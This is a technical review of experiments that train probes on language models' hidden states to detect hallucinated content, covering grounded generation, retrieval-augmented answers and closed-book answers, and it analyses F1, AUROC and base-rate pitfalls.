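# Whether Language Models' Internal States Reveal Their Own Fabrications: Probe Experiments and the Role of Sparse Probes

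## What it would mean for a model to know it is making things up

In research on language models, a hallucination is generated content that is unsupported, either by a document the model had to work from or by the facts. A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its prose is just as fluent when the content is unsupported, so the style gives readers little warning. But the model computes thousands of intermediate numbers to produce each token, and anyone who runs the model can record them. Researchers train small classifiers, called probes, on those numbers to find out whether they differ between hallucinated and supported text.

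CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) open *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* by asking, "Do language models know when they're hallucinating?" In a footnote, they reword the question after Philip K. Dick's novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?*, asking whether the models know that their electric sheep "are ungrounded". Dreaming here stands for producing unsupported content, and asking this does not require assuming that a model experiences anything. The word "hallucination" can also wrongly suggest experience, because in psychology it means a perception that feels real but has no outside stimulus. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, explain that the term was borrowed because ungrounded text is also hard to tell from the real thing at first glance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language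 Models Hallucinate*, caution that the error "differs fundamentally from the human perceptual experience".

### Support in a source and support in the facts

Hallucinations arise in two kinds of task. In grounded generation, the prompt contains a source, such as a news article to summarise, and the output should rely only on that source. In closed-book answering, the model has no source and answers from what it learned in training. In one closed-book example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

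*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term "hallucination" from machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence, through summarisation to today's looser use for any fluent falsehood. The paper gives an example in which the earlier and later uses conflict. A prompt states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and asks where he lives, and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while a researcher on open-domain question answering might not, because it is true.

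In grounded generation, Ji and colleagues distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. CH-Wang and colleagues use this distinction and illustrate it with a passage in which Deckard, the hero of Dick's novel, can now buy his wife, Iran, a Nubian goat in Los Angeles. A summary saying that Deckard can now afford to buy his wife an animal is faithful to the passage. "Deckard can purchase a goat in Iran" is an intrinsic hallucination because it mistakes his wife's name for the country. "A Nubian goat is a British domestic goat breed" is an extrinsic hallucination because the passage doesn't mention this, even though CH-Wang and colleagues accept it as correct. A true statement can therefore be a hallucination. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that such additions sometimes make a text more informative, but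 most researchers are wary of them because they can't be checked against the source.

Papers define these labels differently, so their results are easy to misread. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses "extrinsic" for output inconsistent with the model's training data, and it does not count plain factual error as hallucination. Under this definition, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 does not hallucinate if, after the Paris games, it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics host, because the answer is out of date but consistent with its training data.

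What a probe must detect depends on how fabrication is defined. A closed-book error is a mismatch between the output and the world, and a probe can detect it only if the model's weights hold something relevant to the truth. CH-Wang and colleagues contrast this with a chatbot that answers from a company's internal documents. The weights may hold nothing about these documents, which may be specialised and short-lived, so the probe has to detect a mismatch between the output and the prompt. Success at one of these tasks does not by itself show that a probe can do the other.

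### Hidden states, neurons and probes

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each layer the model holds, for every token, a long vector of numbers called the hidden state. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe a layer as two additions to this vector. Leaving out some rescaling, they are:

h′ = h + attention(h)

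h_new = h′ + feedforward(h′)

The attention step brings in information from other tokens, such as those in an article the model is summarising. The feed-forward step works on each token separately, and researchers have linked it to the recall of stored facts. Because each step adds to the vector, the hidden state at a given layer is a running total of what the layers below have contributed.

Neurons are part of the feed-forward step, which in its classic form computes W₂ f(W₁h′ + b₁) + b₂. The matrix W₁ expands the hidden state into a much longer list of numbers, the function f transforms each number separately (in the original design it sets negative values to zero), and W₂ compresses the list back to the size of the hidden state. A neuron is one entry in the long list, and its activation is its value for a given token. Barez and colleagues report that many neurons respond to several seemingly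 unrelated concepts, which makes it harder to tell what a neuron represents when a sparse probe (a probe restricted to a few neurons or features) selects it.

The simplest probe is linear. It takes the hidden state h of one token and computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The weights w contain one number for each entry of h, and b is a constant. w defines a direction in the space of hidden states. The probe measures how far h lies along that direction, and the sigmoid turns the distance into a probability. Training changes only w and b and leaves the model fixed. CH-Wang and colleagues had people mark the unsupported spans in each text, labeled every token inside those spans 1 and every other token 0, and adjusted w and b until the probabilities fitted the labels as well as possible.

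A probe with thousands of weights can memorise its training examples, so only its performance on examples held out of training counts. CH-Wang and colleagues trained on 70 per cent of their data, used 10 per cent to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and tested on the remaining 20 per cent. Another check is the control task, in which experimenters assign labels at random and see how well a probe can learn them. If it learns random labels almost as well as real ones, its score reflects the probe's capacity more than the contents of the hidden state. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, cautions that this check suits properties of single words and that it is less clear how to extend it to whole sentences. The check is hard to apply to hallucination because the same word can be accurate in one summary and made up in another.

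Researchers can feed any finished text through a model, even text it did not write, and record the hidden states the model would have had while producing it. This procedure, called forced decoding, lets them probe errors that a human editor planted and examine one model's output using another model's hidden states.

### F1, AUROC and the base rate

A probe outputs a probability, and someone must choose the threshold above which it raises a flag. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. Recall is the share of hallucinations that are flagged. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, equal to 2tp/(2tp + fp + fn), where tp is the number of correct flags, fp the number of false alarms and fn the number of missed hallucinations.

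F1 has an awkward property. Consider a detector that flags everything without looking. It catches every hallucination, so its recall is 1, and its precision is simply the base rate r, the share of outputs that are hallucinated. Its score is therefore

F1 = 2r/(1 + r).

Flagging everything gives an F1 score of 0.44 at a base rate of 28 per cent and 0.82 at 70 per cent. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove that this strategy maximizes expected F1 for a classifier with no information, whatever the base rate. *The Dutch Draw* (2022), a study of baselines that ignore their input, reaches the same result.

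CH-Wang and colleagues use three datasets with widely different base rates, which show how much this matters. As a reference point, they report the F1 of flagging responses at random by coin flip, with the coin's bias tuned to maximise F1. The last column below is calculated for a hypothetical detector that catches 80 per cent of hallucinations and wrongly flags 20 per cent of sound outputs.

| Data | Base rate | F1, flag everything | F1, tuned coin | F1, imaginary detector |
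|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 28% | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Restaurant descriptions | 54% | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Dialogue replies | 70% | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

The imaginary detector separates sound from unsound equally well in every row, yet its F1 rises from 0.69 to 0.85. It beats blind flagging by a wide margin on the news summaries but only barely on the dialogue replies. An F1 of 0.85 means little without the base rate. The score also depends on which class is the target. If the aim were to find sound replies, blind flagging, which calls every reply hallucinated, would score zero.

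AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids both difficulties. It is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen hallucinated case higher than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting half. Perfect ranking gives 1, while guessing or flagging everything gives 0.5 at any base rate. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) prefer it in *Masked by Consensus* because the share of correct answers varies across their datasets. However, AUROC does not show how many flags are false alarms in practice. If only 20 outputs in 1,000 were hallucinated, the imaginary detector would catch 16 of them and wrongly flag 196 sound ones, yet its AUROC would be no worse.

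### Four senses of "know"

CH-Wang and colleagues end their paper by answering the question of whether language models know they are making things up with "Yes, they do." How much this answer claims depends on what "know" means. Probe studies bear on at least four claims, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the next.

The most modest claim is that a probe can decode from a model's hidden states whether the model is making something up. This means that, on held-out data, a classifier given the hidden states predicts the hallucination label better than a baseline that ignores them. Tests on a different task or dataset then show whether the probe found something general or a quirk of its training data. If the invented details in one dataset are mostly numbers, for example, a probe that recognises numbers will do well there and fail elsewhere. Researchers use sparse probes and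 sparse autoencoders (networks trained to break hidden states into separate, often readable features) to study where the information sits. None of this amounts to knowledge in the ordinary sense, just as tree rings carry information about a tree's age without the tree knowing its age. *Are language models rational?* (2024), a philosophical paper, makes the same distinction between carrying information about the world and believing something about it.

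A stronger claim is that the model uses the information. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that probing measures what is available in a representation, "not causal use". A hidden state may contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer reads. To test for use, researchers have to intervene. They can remove the probe's direction w from the hidden state h by replacing h with h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w. They can also copy the component along that direction from one run of the model into another, or increase or decrease the activation of selected neurons. If the model uses the information, these changes should affect its behaviour, for example by making it more or less likely to invent an answer. Barez and colleagues warn that a null result is only weak evidence that the information is unused, since the model may hold the same information elsewhere, and that removal can produce a misleading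 effect by damaging neighbouring information. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) makes use one of four requirements for calling an internal state belief-like, along with accuracy, coherence and uniformity across domains.

Self-knowledge usually also implies a source of information that others lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger: you can tell that you are hungry without watching your own behaviour, and other people cannot. Philosophers call this privileged access. A probe can succeed even if the model has no such access. Anyone who reads a question about an obscure person's birthday can guess that the answer will be wrong, and a probe could make the same guess from a hidden state that encodes only the person's obscurity. To test for privileged access, Ashuach and colleagues train one probe on the hidden states of the model that answers and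 another on those of a different model reading the same question. Both probes predict whether the first model's answer is right. The result points to private information only if the probe on the answering model's own states does better. A tie is harder to interpret, because when two models fail on the same questions, the states of one can predict the errors of the other. Ashuach and colleagues therefore also compare the probes on questions where one model succeeds and the other fails. For text that already exists, forced decoding through an observer model allows a similar comparison.

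Finally, "the model knows" may mean that it can report that it is making something up. Experimenters may ask the model to rate its confidence before it answers, or measure the probability it assigns to its own answer being correct. They then compare these signals with a probe's output on the same items, as *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) does. Accuracy alone does not make a report genuine. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that correctly calls itself a transformer because it learned the phrase in training, not because it inspected its own workings. A genuine report has to depend on the internal state it describes, by a route that does not pass through the model's own output. A model's warning that its answer looks implausible on rereading may be useful, but it fails this condition, because *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection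 in AI* (2025) requires a self-report to be more accurate than the judgement of another model that sees the same prompt and text.

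## Probes on text generated from a source

CH-Wang and colleagues based their "yes" on an experiment with Llama-2-13B, an open model from Meta. The model performed three grounded generation tasks: summarising news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, continuing conversations using one supplied sentence of knowledge, and turning lists of attributes into restaurant descriptions. In one summary, it wrote that "six to 11 hurricanes" were forecast, but the final forecast in the article was six to nine. In a chat about bowling, it wrote that a "turkey" takes four consecutive strikes, although the number in the supplied sentence was three. It also placed a restaurant called The Wrestlers by the riverside when the attributes included only the name and the high prices.

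To get plenty of both sound and hallucinated outputs, the experimenters sampled each token from the two most likely candidates and chose how many worked examples to put in each prompt (none for summaries, two for dialogue, nine for restaurants). The resulting hallucination rates of 28, 70 and 54 per cent therefore depend partly on the design and don't show how often Llama-2 hallucinates in ordinary use.

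Seventeen annotators practised on 50 items per task, and the researchers revised the guidelines after checking the annotators' work. Three annotators then read each of the 4,684 summaries, 924 dialogue replies and 4,998 restaurant descriptions. They marked the smallest spans of text that would have to change for the source to support the output. In the bowling reply, that span is the word "four". A reply that only gave an opinion and ignored the supplied knowledge counted as a single hallucinated span. A token counted as hallucinated if at least two of the three annotators had marked it.

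The annotators often disagreed. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.39 for whether a summary contained any hallucination, 0.50 for dialogue and 0.55 for restaurants.

### Three probe designs

CH-Wang and colleagues trained a separate probe on the output of each attention step and each feed-forward step, for a total of 80 probes across the 40 layers of Llama-2-13B. The simplest design is the linear probe described earlier, sigmoid(w·hᵢ + b). It uses only hᵢ, the hidden state of the i-th output token, to estimate the probability that the token's label yᵢ is 1.

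A hallucination may not show in the hidden state of the marked word itself. The signal could already be present a few tokens earlier, or it could appear only later, once the model has processed the unsupported words as part of its own context. The attention-pooling probe therefore takes a weighted average of all the hidden states up to the current token:

p(yᵢ = 1) = sigmoid(w·h̄ᵢ), where h̄ᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼhⱼ and αᵢⱼ = exp(q·hⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q·hₖ)

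Both sums run from the first token of the output to the i-th. The vector q is learned along with w, and tokens whose hidden states point in the direction of q get more weight in the average.

The ensemble probe combines the outputs of all 80 single probes:

p(yᵢ = 1) = sigmoid(Σ βₗₘ pₗₘ)

Here l is the layer and m is the step (attention or feed-forward). The experimenters trained the 80 probes, froze them, and then learned the weights β.

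To judge a whole response, the researchers pooled over all its tokens and trained the probe on a single label, which was 1 if the response contained any hallucinated token.

### Whole responses

The table gives F1 on the test data. The first row repeats the earlier baseline, which uses the base rates of the full datasets. The other rows give the scores CH-Wang and colleagues report. Sequence log-probability is the average log-probability the model assigned to the tokens it generated, so it measures the model's confidence in its wording and can be computed without a probe.

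| Detector | News summaries | Dialogue replies | Restaurant descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Sequence log-probability | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| ChatGPT, asked yes or no | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Expert human | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Best single-layer probe | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Ensemble probe | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

The ensemble probe's highest score, 0.94, is on dialogue, where blind flagging already scores 0.82. A fairer measure is how much of the gap between blind flagging and a perfect score each detector closes. The ensemble probe closes 56 per cent of it on news summaries, 66 per cent on dialogue and 67 per cent on restaurants, while the expert closes 20, 38 and 30 per cent. By this measure, the probe does about equally well on dialogue and restaurants, somewhat worse on news, and clearly better than blind flagging on all three.

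Sequence log-probability is useful only on the news summaries. On the other two tasks it is at best barely better than flagging everything. The probes therefore pick up something that the model's average confidence in its own words does not capture.

It is less clear whether the probes detect anything that a reader of the text could not. CH-Wang and colleagues compared them with several detectors that read only the source and the output. The best of these on news, an entailment method called SummaC, scored 0.68. But the probes were trained on thousands of annotated examples, while the text-only detectors were not trained on the annotations at all. Those that output a continuous score only had their thresholds adjusted on the validation data. Some of the probes' lead may therefore come from training rather than from access to hidden states. A fair test would compare probes with a text-only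 classifier trained on the same labels, as later work on retrieved documents does.

### Spans and partial credit

Pointing to the words that are wrong is more useful than flagging a whole response. CH-Wang and colleagues give a probe partial credit for this rather than requiring an exact match, because even the annotators often disagreed about where a hallucination began and ended. Recall is the fraction of each annotated span that the probe covers, averaged over annotated spans. Precision is the fraction of each predicted span that lies inside an annotation, averaged over predicted spans.

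Suppose the annotators marked one span of four tokens. The probe predicts a span of three tokens, two of which fall inside the annotation, and also flags one stray token elsewhere. Recall is 2/4 = 0.50. The three-token span scores 2/3 and the stray token scores 0, so precision is (2/3 + 0)/2 = 0.33. F1 is then 0.40. Counting tokens instead of spans would give 0.50 for precision, recall and F1. The span-based F1 is lower because the stray token counts as much as the three-token span.

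On this score, the ensemble of pooling probes reached 0.55 on news summaries, 0.81 on dialogue and 0.56 on restaurants, and the expert reached 0.40, 0.84 and 0.56. No simple formula gives the score for blind flagging, because its precision depends on how much of each response is hallucinated. The closest baseline is the tuned coin, which can be tuned to flag everything and scored 0.31, 0.75 and 0.13. The coin probably does so well on dialogue because many hallucinations there fill the whole reply, as when the model offers only an opinion. The ensemble's 0.81 on dialogue is therefore its weakest result despite being its highest score, since it is only 0.06 above the coin's. Its 0.56 on restaurants is far more informative, because random flagging almost never marks the right few words.

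The simplest probe, a linear probe on a single layer, did nearly as well as the others. It scored 0.52, 0.77 and 0.54, within four points of the full ensemble on every task.

### The comparison with an expert

According to the paper's abstract, the probes surpassed "an expert human annotator" at flagging responses, but the study's design does not support the broader conclusion that the model's hidden states register errors a careful reader misses.

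The ground truth in this experiment is the majority vote of a team of annotators. The team labeled both the training and test data, so the probe learned from the same people whose labels it was scored against. The expert was a professional annotator from outside the team who studied the training annotations and did a practice round with feedback before labeling the test set. Many of the labels rest on conventions. Under the guidelines, "high prices" counts as a hallucination when the attributes say "more than £30", as does "1 out of 5" when they say the customer rating is low. A person who judges the text differently from the team is marked wrong each time, but a classifier can learn the team's conventions and habitual oversights from about 3,500 labeled restaurant descriptions.

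Single readers also tend to do worse than panels. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), a team labeled sentences against long source documents. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were right about 77 per cent of the time, and when two of them agreed, they were right 89 per cent of the time. CH-Wang and colleagues compared one reader with a majority of three, so the single reader would be expected to do somewhat worse, especially on news, where every claim has to be checked against a long article.

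The panel could also be wrong. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) examined four benchmarks in which people gave each summary a single verdict. By definition, one unsupported sentence should make a summary unfaithful. They had five language models judge every sentence and found that the human verdicts often tracked the average of the sentence judgements more closely than the worst one. This held for all five models on two benchmarks and for three of the five on the others. They then reviewed a sample of summaries that people had passed but in which all five models objected to at least one sentence. Of the 78 disputed sentences, 61 were unfaithful. Scoring against such lenient labels would count an expert's correct detections as false alarms and give a probe trained on them credit for missing the same errors.

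This bias may be weaker in the CH-Wang data, because marking exact spans forces annotators to look at details. But we can't tell from an F1 score whether the expert missed errors or found ones that the panel had overlooked. The comparison does show that the probe predicts this panel's verdicts better than one newly trained annotator does, which is useful to anyone who wants more labels of the same kind. Showing that the probe is better at finding unsupported content would require a new group of people to review the cases where the probe and the expert disagree.

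### Where the signal appears and which errors it catches

The probes reached 95 per cent of their best score as early as layer 4 of 40. Performance then rose gradually until between layers 10 and 20 and usually declined afterwards. On news summaries, however, it climbed again and peaked at the last layer. Probes on feed-forward outputs did slightly better than probes on attention outputs and peaked at slightly deeper layers.

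The layer-4 figure is less striking given how well blind flagging already scores on dialogue. The best single-layer probe there scores 0.93, and 95 per cent of that is 0.88. Since blind flagging scores 0.82, a probe at 0.88 achieves only a little over half of the best probe's improvement over blind flagging. On news summaries, where blind flagging scores 0.44, a probe at 95 per cent of the best score achieves almost nine-tenths of that improvement. Even so, such an early signal suggests that part of what the probes detect is simple. Four layers of attention are enough to register whether a number or a name in the output also occurs in the source, and that alone would expose many invented details. A subtle misreading of the source probably takes more processing to detect.

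The results by type of error suggest the same conclusion. Extrinsic hallucinations (additions) were easier to detect at every layer than intrinsic ones (contradictions). CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that extrinsic errors reflect a failure to find the needed information in the source, while intrinsic errors reflect a misunderstanding of what is there. The difference may also be due to frequency. Extrinsic errors were 1.8 times as common, so the probes may have had more of them to learn from, and F1 tends to be higher for more common classes. The curves they plot for this comparison also come from summaries that people had edited to introduce errors, not from the model's own mistakes.

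### Errors planted on purpose

Researchers know exactly where planted errors are, but such errors can make detection look easier than it is. CH-Wang and colleagues built datasets of planted errors for all three tasks, with half the responses unsupported. They took edited news summaries from an existing collection. For dialogue and restaurants, they kept the human-written response and altered the source, for instance by deleting an attribute that the description mentions. Ensemble probes trained and tested on these data scored 0.86, 0.95 and 0.99. Flagging every response would score 0.67, so the probes closed 58, 85 and 97 per cent of the gap between that and a perfect score, compared with 56, 66 and 67 per cent on the model's own errors. Probes trained on planted errors did worse on the model's own errors in every task, so the two kinds of data are not interchangeable.

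O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) report even higher scores on news articles in *A Single Direction of Truth*. They had GPT-4.1 write continuations of articles, some strictly faithful and some containing a plausible but unsupported or contradictory detail. A linear probe on the hidden state at the final full stop scored an F1 of 0.99 on CNN and Daily Mail articles and 0.97 on BBC articles. But measures of word overlap scored within about 15 points of the probe, so counting new words and phrases was enough to catch most of the planted details. Sentences written under an instruction to invent may also differ in style from those written under an instruction to stay faithful.

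Their second dataset removes the easy clues. Each item is a short story whose last sentence may conflict with what came before; for example, a bald character goes for a haircut. The probe's F1 fell to 0.75, and word overlap scored 0.66, about what flagging every story would score on an evenly divided set. This fits the evidence that contradictions are harder for probes to detect than additions. It also shows that an F1 of 0.99 on planted errors is weak evidence of how well a probe would detect mistakes that a model makes unprompted.

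### Answers based on retrieved documents

Most recent work on grounded generation concerns retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a collection of documents and puts the relevant passages into the prompt. The standard test is RAGTruth, which *LUMINA* (2025) describes as 15,090 training and 2,700 test responses in which people marked the unsupported spans. The responses cover question answering, summarisation and descriptions of structured data, and they come from six models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama-2. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) reports that RAGTruth's annotators left many hallucinated spans unmarked, so when a detector finds these spans, they are counted as false alarms.

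Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, trained a linear probe to predict whether a RAGTruth response contains anything unsupported. They gave the passages, the question and the finished response to an observer model, different from the one that wrote the response, and applied the probe to the observer's hidden states, averaged over the response tokens. Across four observer models, AUROC on the test set ranged from 0.879 to 0.894.

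This study includes the text-only comparison that CH-Wang and colleagues lacked. LettuceDetect, a language model fine-tuned on the RAGTruth annotations, marks unsupported spans using only the text. Its larger version had an AUROC of 0.864, 0.030 below the best probe, but its F1 at the default threshold was higher, at 0.792 compared with the probe's 0.763. Flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.52. When a text classifier learns from the same labels, hidden states therefore keep only a small advantage in ranking and none at a fixed threshold. The two methods make partly different mistakes, so averaging their scores raised AUROC to 0.924 and F1 to 0.820. The probe helped most on summaries, where it scored 0.838 and the text classifier scored 0.746.

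Pooling all the test responses also inflates these figures. GPT-4 hallucinated in 9.3 per cent of its responses and Mistral-7B in 55.8 per cent, so a detector that recognised only each model's writing style would rank responses better than chance. Rathmayr and colleagues therefore calculated AUROC separately for each model's responses, and the average fell from 0.894 to 0.857. Averaging over the three tasks gave 0.859. Response length explains little of the probe's performance. Longer responses contain more hallucinations, and length alone reaches an AUROC of 0.664, but the probe still scored 0.881 when the researchers compared only responses of similar length.

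Hallucinations are harder to flag when they are rare. On responses from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, about one in ten of which is hallucinated, the probe's F1 dropped to 0.40. Flagging responses without examining them would score less than 0.19, so the probe is still useful, but a threshold suited to a hallucination rate of 35 per cent works poorly when the rate is 10 per cent.

The experiments also show that such a probe can easily memorise its training data. The largest reading model represents each response with 5,120 numbers. A probe that used all of them under the default settings ranked the training responses almost perfectly (AUROC 0.9995) but scored only 0.801 on the test set. Compressing the numbers to 512 combinations before training raised the test score to 0.894, and a stronger penalty on large weights also raised it. CH-Wang and colleagues trained their single-layer probes without this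 penalty and relied on stopping the training early, so their results may understate how much information the hidden states contain.

Rathmayr and colleagues also found that averaging over the whole response beat reading a single token at every layer they tested, by at least 0.07 AUROC. *LatentAudit* (2026) found the same using a distance measure on hidden states. On medical questions, averaging the eight most salient answer tokens gave an AUROC of 0.942, compared with 0.884 for the last token alone. In Rathmayr and colleagues' tests, layers near the middle worked best, and reading the final layer instead lowered AUROC by 0.054 to 0.078. They tested only the upper half of each model, so their results cannot confirm or refute the early signal at layer 4.

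Comparisons with older detectors depend heavily on which responses each study used. ReDeEP, which estimates how much a response relies on the retrieved passages and how much on memory, had a reported AUROC of 0.824 on Llama-2-13B's responses. The Grounding Probe scores 0.916 on that model's responses, but it was trained on RAGTruth's human labels, whereas ReDeEP's score was not. The detector in *LUMINA*, which also weighs context against memory, had a reported AUROC of 0.857 on the two GPT models, where the Grounding Probe averages 0.818. Rathmayr and colleagues therefore do not claim that their probe is more accurate than the *LUMINA* detector, only that it can be used on models whose weights are secret.

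### Locating the unsupported words

Only a small part of a typical RAGTruth response is hallucinated. In the test set, nearly two-thirds of the data descriptions contain an error, but errors make up about 4 per cent of their tokens. Errors make up 5 per cent of the tokens in question answering and 3 per cent in summaries. A detector that flagged every token would therefore have an F1 of 0.10 or less.

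Ogasa and Arase (2025), in *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features*, looked for hallucinated tokens using attention weights instead of hidden states. An attention weight measures how much one token draws on another. For every token and every attention head (one of the parallel units that compute these weights), they measured how much attention the token receives from later tokens, how evenly that attention is spread, and how widely the token's own attention is spread over earlier tokens. A small transformer used these measurements to label each token, taking into account that hallucinated tokens tend to come in runs. One summary in their data said that national parks would be free on "April 18-19 and 25-26", but the article mentioned only one free weekend. Their detector marked the dates, while a language model fine-tuned to find hallucinated spans missed them.

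As with whole responses, internal signals did not clearly outperform a text classifier trained on the same labels. With Llama-3-8B as the reading model, the best attention-based probes had a token-level F1 of 0.56 on question answering, 0.55 on data descriptions and 0.45 on summaries. The same model fine-tuned on the text scored 0.60, 0.50 and 0.42.

Ogasa and Arase also broke down their results by type of error, and one version of their detector was best at whichever type was more common in the task. In question answering, where evident additions outnumber evident contradictions by more than nine to one, it caught 74 per cent of the tokens in evident additions and 4 per cent of those in evident contradictions. In summaries, where evident additions are almost twice as common, it caught 47 and 16 per cent. In data descriptions, where evident additions are slightly rarer, it caught 51 and 65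 per cent. This link between frequency and detection casts doubt on the idea that additions are inherently easier to detect than contradictions, and it could also explain part of what CH-Wang and colleagues observed.

A probe that reads a single hidden state might succeed just by recognising the kinds of words that are often wrong, such as dates. Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, designed a method that targets the influence of the source more directly. They run the same answer through a model twice, once with the retrieved documents and once without, and subtract:

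Δhᵢ = hᵢ(with documents) − hᵢ(without documents)

If a token is based on the documents, its hidden state should change when they are removed. A token may also depend on them indirectly, by following from something stated earlier in the answer. The method therefore calculates a second quantity, which removes the change that preceding answer tokens pass on:

cᵢ = Δhᵢ − Σⱼ aᵢⱼΔhⱼ

The sum runs over the earlier tokens of the answer, and aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from token i to token j. A small neural network takes Δhᵢ and cᵢ as input, and a final step smooths its scores so that neighbouring tokens tend to get the same label.

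On RAGTruth's question-answering data, the method had a token-level AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94, depending on the reading model. Its average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall, was 0.55 to 0.59. Random guessing would score roughly the base rate of 5 per cent, so this is more than ten times better, but many flags are still wrong, which the AUROC does not show. A probe that read only the hidden states computed with the documents had an average precision of 0.39 to 0.42. RAGLens, built from sparse autoencoder features in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), reached 0.42 to 0.46.

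For one reading model, Furumai and colleagues added the components one at a time. Subtraction raised average precision from the ordinary probe's 0.42 to 0.47, the correction for earlier tokens raised it to 0.53, and smoothing raised it to 0.59. About a third of the improvement comes from smoothing, which does not use the source and helps because people mark hallucinations in continuous stretches. The other two-thirds suggest that hidden states carry information about how a word relates to the documents, beyond what kind of word it is. Most of the advantage over RAGLens disappeared when the task was only to flag whole answers.

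The source can also be an image. In *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions*, Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues (2026) trained probes on models that answer questions about images, using data in four languages. The probes located hallucinated text about as well as the best single fine-tuned judge model. Adding them to a committee of five such judges did not improve its results, because the probes tended to make the same errors as the judges.

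Disagreement among human annotators limits what tests of any of these detectors can show. In the picture data, 80 to 86 per cent of the characters marked as hallucinated were marked by only one of three annotators. CH-Wang and colleagues' rule, which requires two votes out of three, would have labelled all of these characters as not hallucinated, whether the one annotator was mistaken or the other two had missed an error.

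## Probes on answers given from memory

When a model answers from memory, without a source text, the answer can conflict only with what the model's weights store. If the model learned the wrong birthday for someone and repeats it, the answer agrees with the weights, and a probe may have no mismatch to detect.

Many other closed-book errors occur because the model has learned nothing about the subject and guesses, or because it has stored the fact but fails to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compares failed recall to having a word on the tip of one's tongue, and reports that models can recognise some answers in a multiple-choice list that they cannot produce unaided. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) estimates how common failed recall is by having models reason step by step before answering questions they had got wrong. Llama-3.1 8B then answered 59 per cent of these questions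 correctly in at least one of 16 attempts, and the 70B version 47 per cent. One success in 16 can be luck, so these figures probably overstate how much the models had stored. But the results of a second test also suggest that the 8B model had stored some of these answers. Supplying the first token of the correct answer corrected 60 per cent of the errors that reasoning had also corrected at least once, compared with 27 per cent of the model's other errors.

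A model can also recall the relevant facts and still answer wrongly. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), models chose between two candidate answers and separately answered a factual question about each candidate. One version of Claude answered both factual questions correctly on 61 per cent of the items where it chose the wrong candidate. A closed-book probe might therefore detect ignorance, failed recall or a conflict between the answer and something else the model has stored, and a good overall score doesn't show which.

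### Early experiments

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained small neural networks as probes to tell true statements from false ones. They assembled 6,084 statements on six topics, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" and the same sentence with 34 in place of 1, and ran them through two open models from Meta. They trained each probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, average accuracy was 71 per cent for OPT-6.7B and 83 per cent for Llama-2-7B, against 50 per cent for guessing.

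The models had not written these statements, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether hidden states reveal a model's own errors. Azaria and Mitchell also tested the probes on 245 statements that OPT-6.7B generated itself. Accuracy fell to 64 per cent at the best layer, but rose to 71 per cent when they used some of the new statements to adjust the threshold. GPT-4, a much stronger model, labelled 84 per cent correctly from the text alone, so the probe was far from the best available detector.

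In *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) used Llama-2-7B's hidden state at the last token of the query, before the model had produced any output, to predict whether its response would be hallucinated. Accuracy averaged 84 per cent across 15 kinds of task. They labelled a response as sound or hallucinated only if three automatic metrics agreed, so the test left out many borderline cases that would have been harder to predict.

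Two further results suggest that this probe did not detect a general awareness of ignorance. A probe trained on question answering was 65 per cent accurate on translation, and one trained on translation was only 38 per cent accurate on question answering. Hidden states from a different model, Mistral-7B, predicted Llama's failures on questions almost as well as Llama's own did (81.0 per cent against 82.6), so much of what the probe detected was probably how hard the question was for models of this size.

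### Reading the exact answer

These early probes read one fixed position, either the end of the statement or the end of the query. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested whether the position matters. A model asked for the capital of Connecticut might name Hartford in a full sentence and then describe the city, but only the tokens of "Hartford" determine whether the answer is right. Orgad and colleagues call these the exact answer tokens and used a language model to find them in each response. They then trained linear probes at every layer and at many token positions, using versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on ten datasets ranging from trivia to arithmetic and common-sense reasoning.
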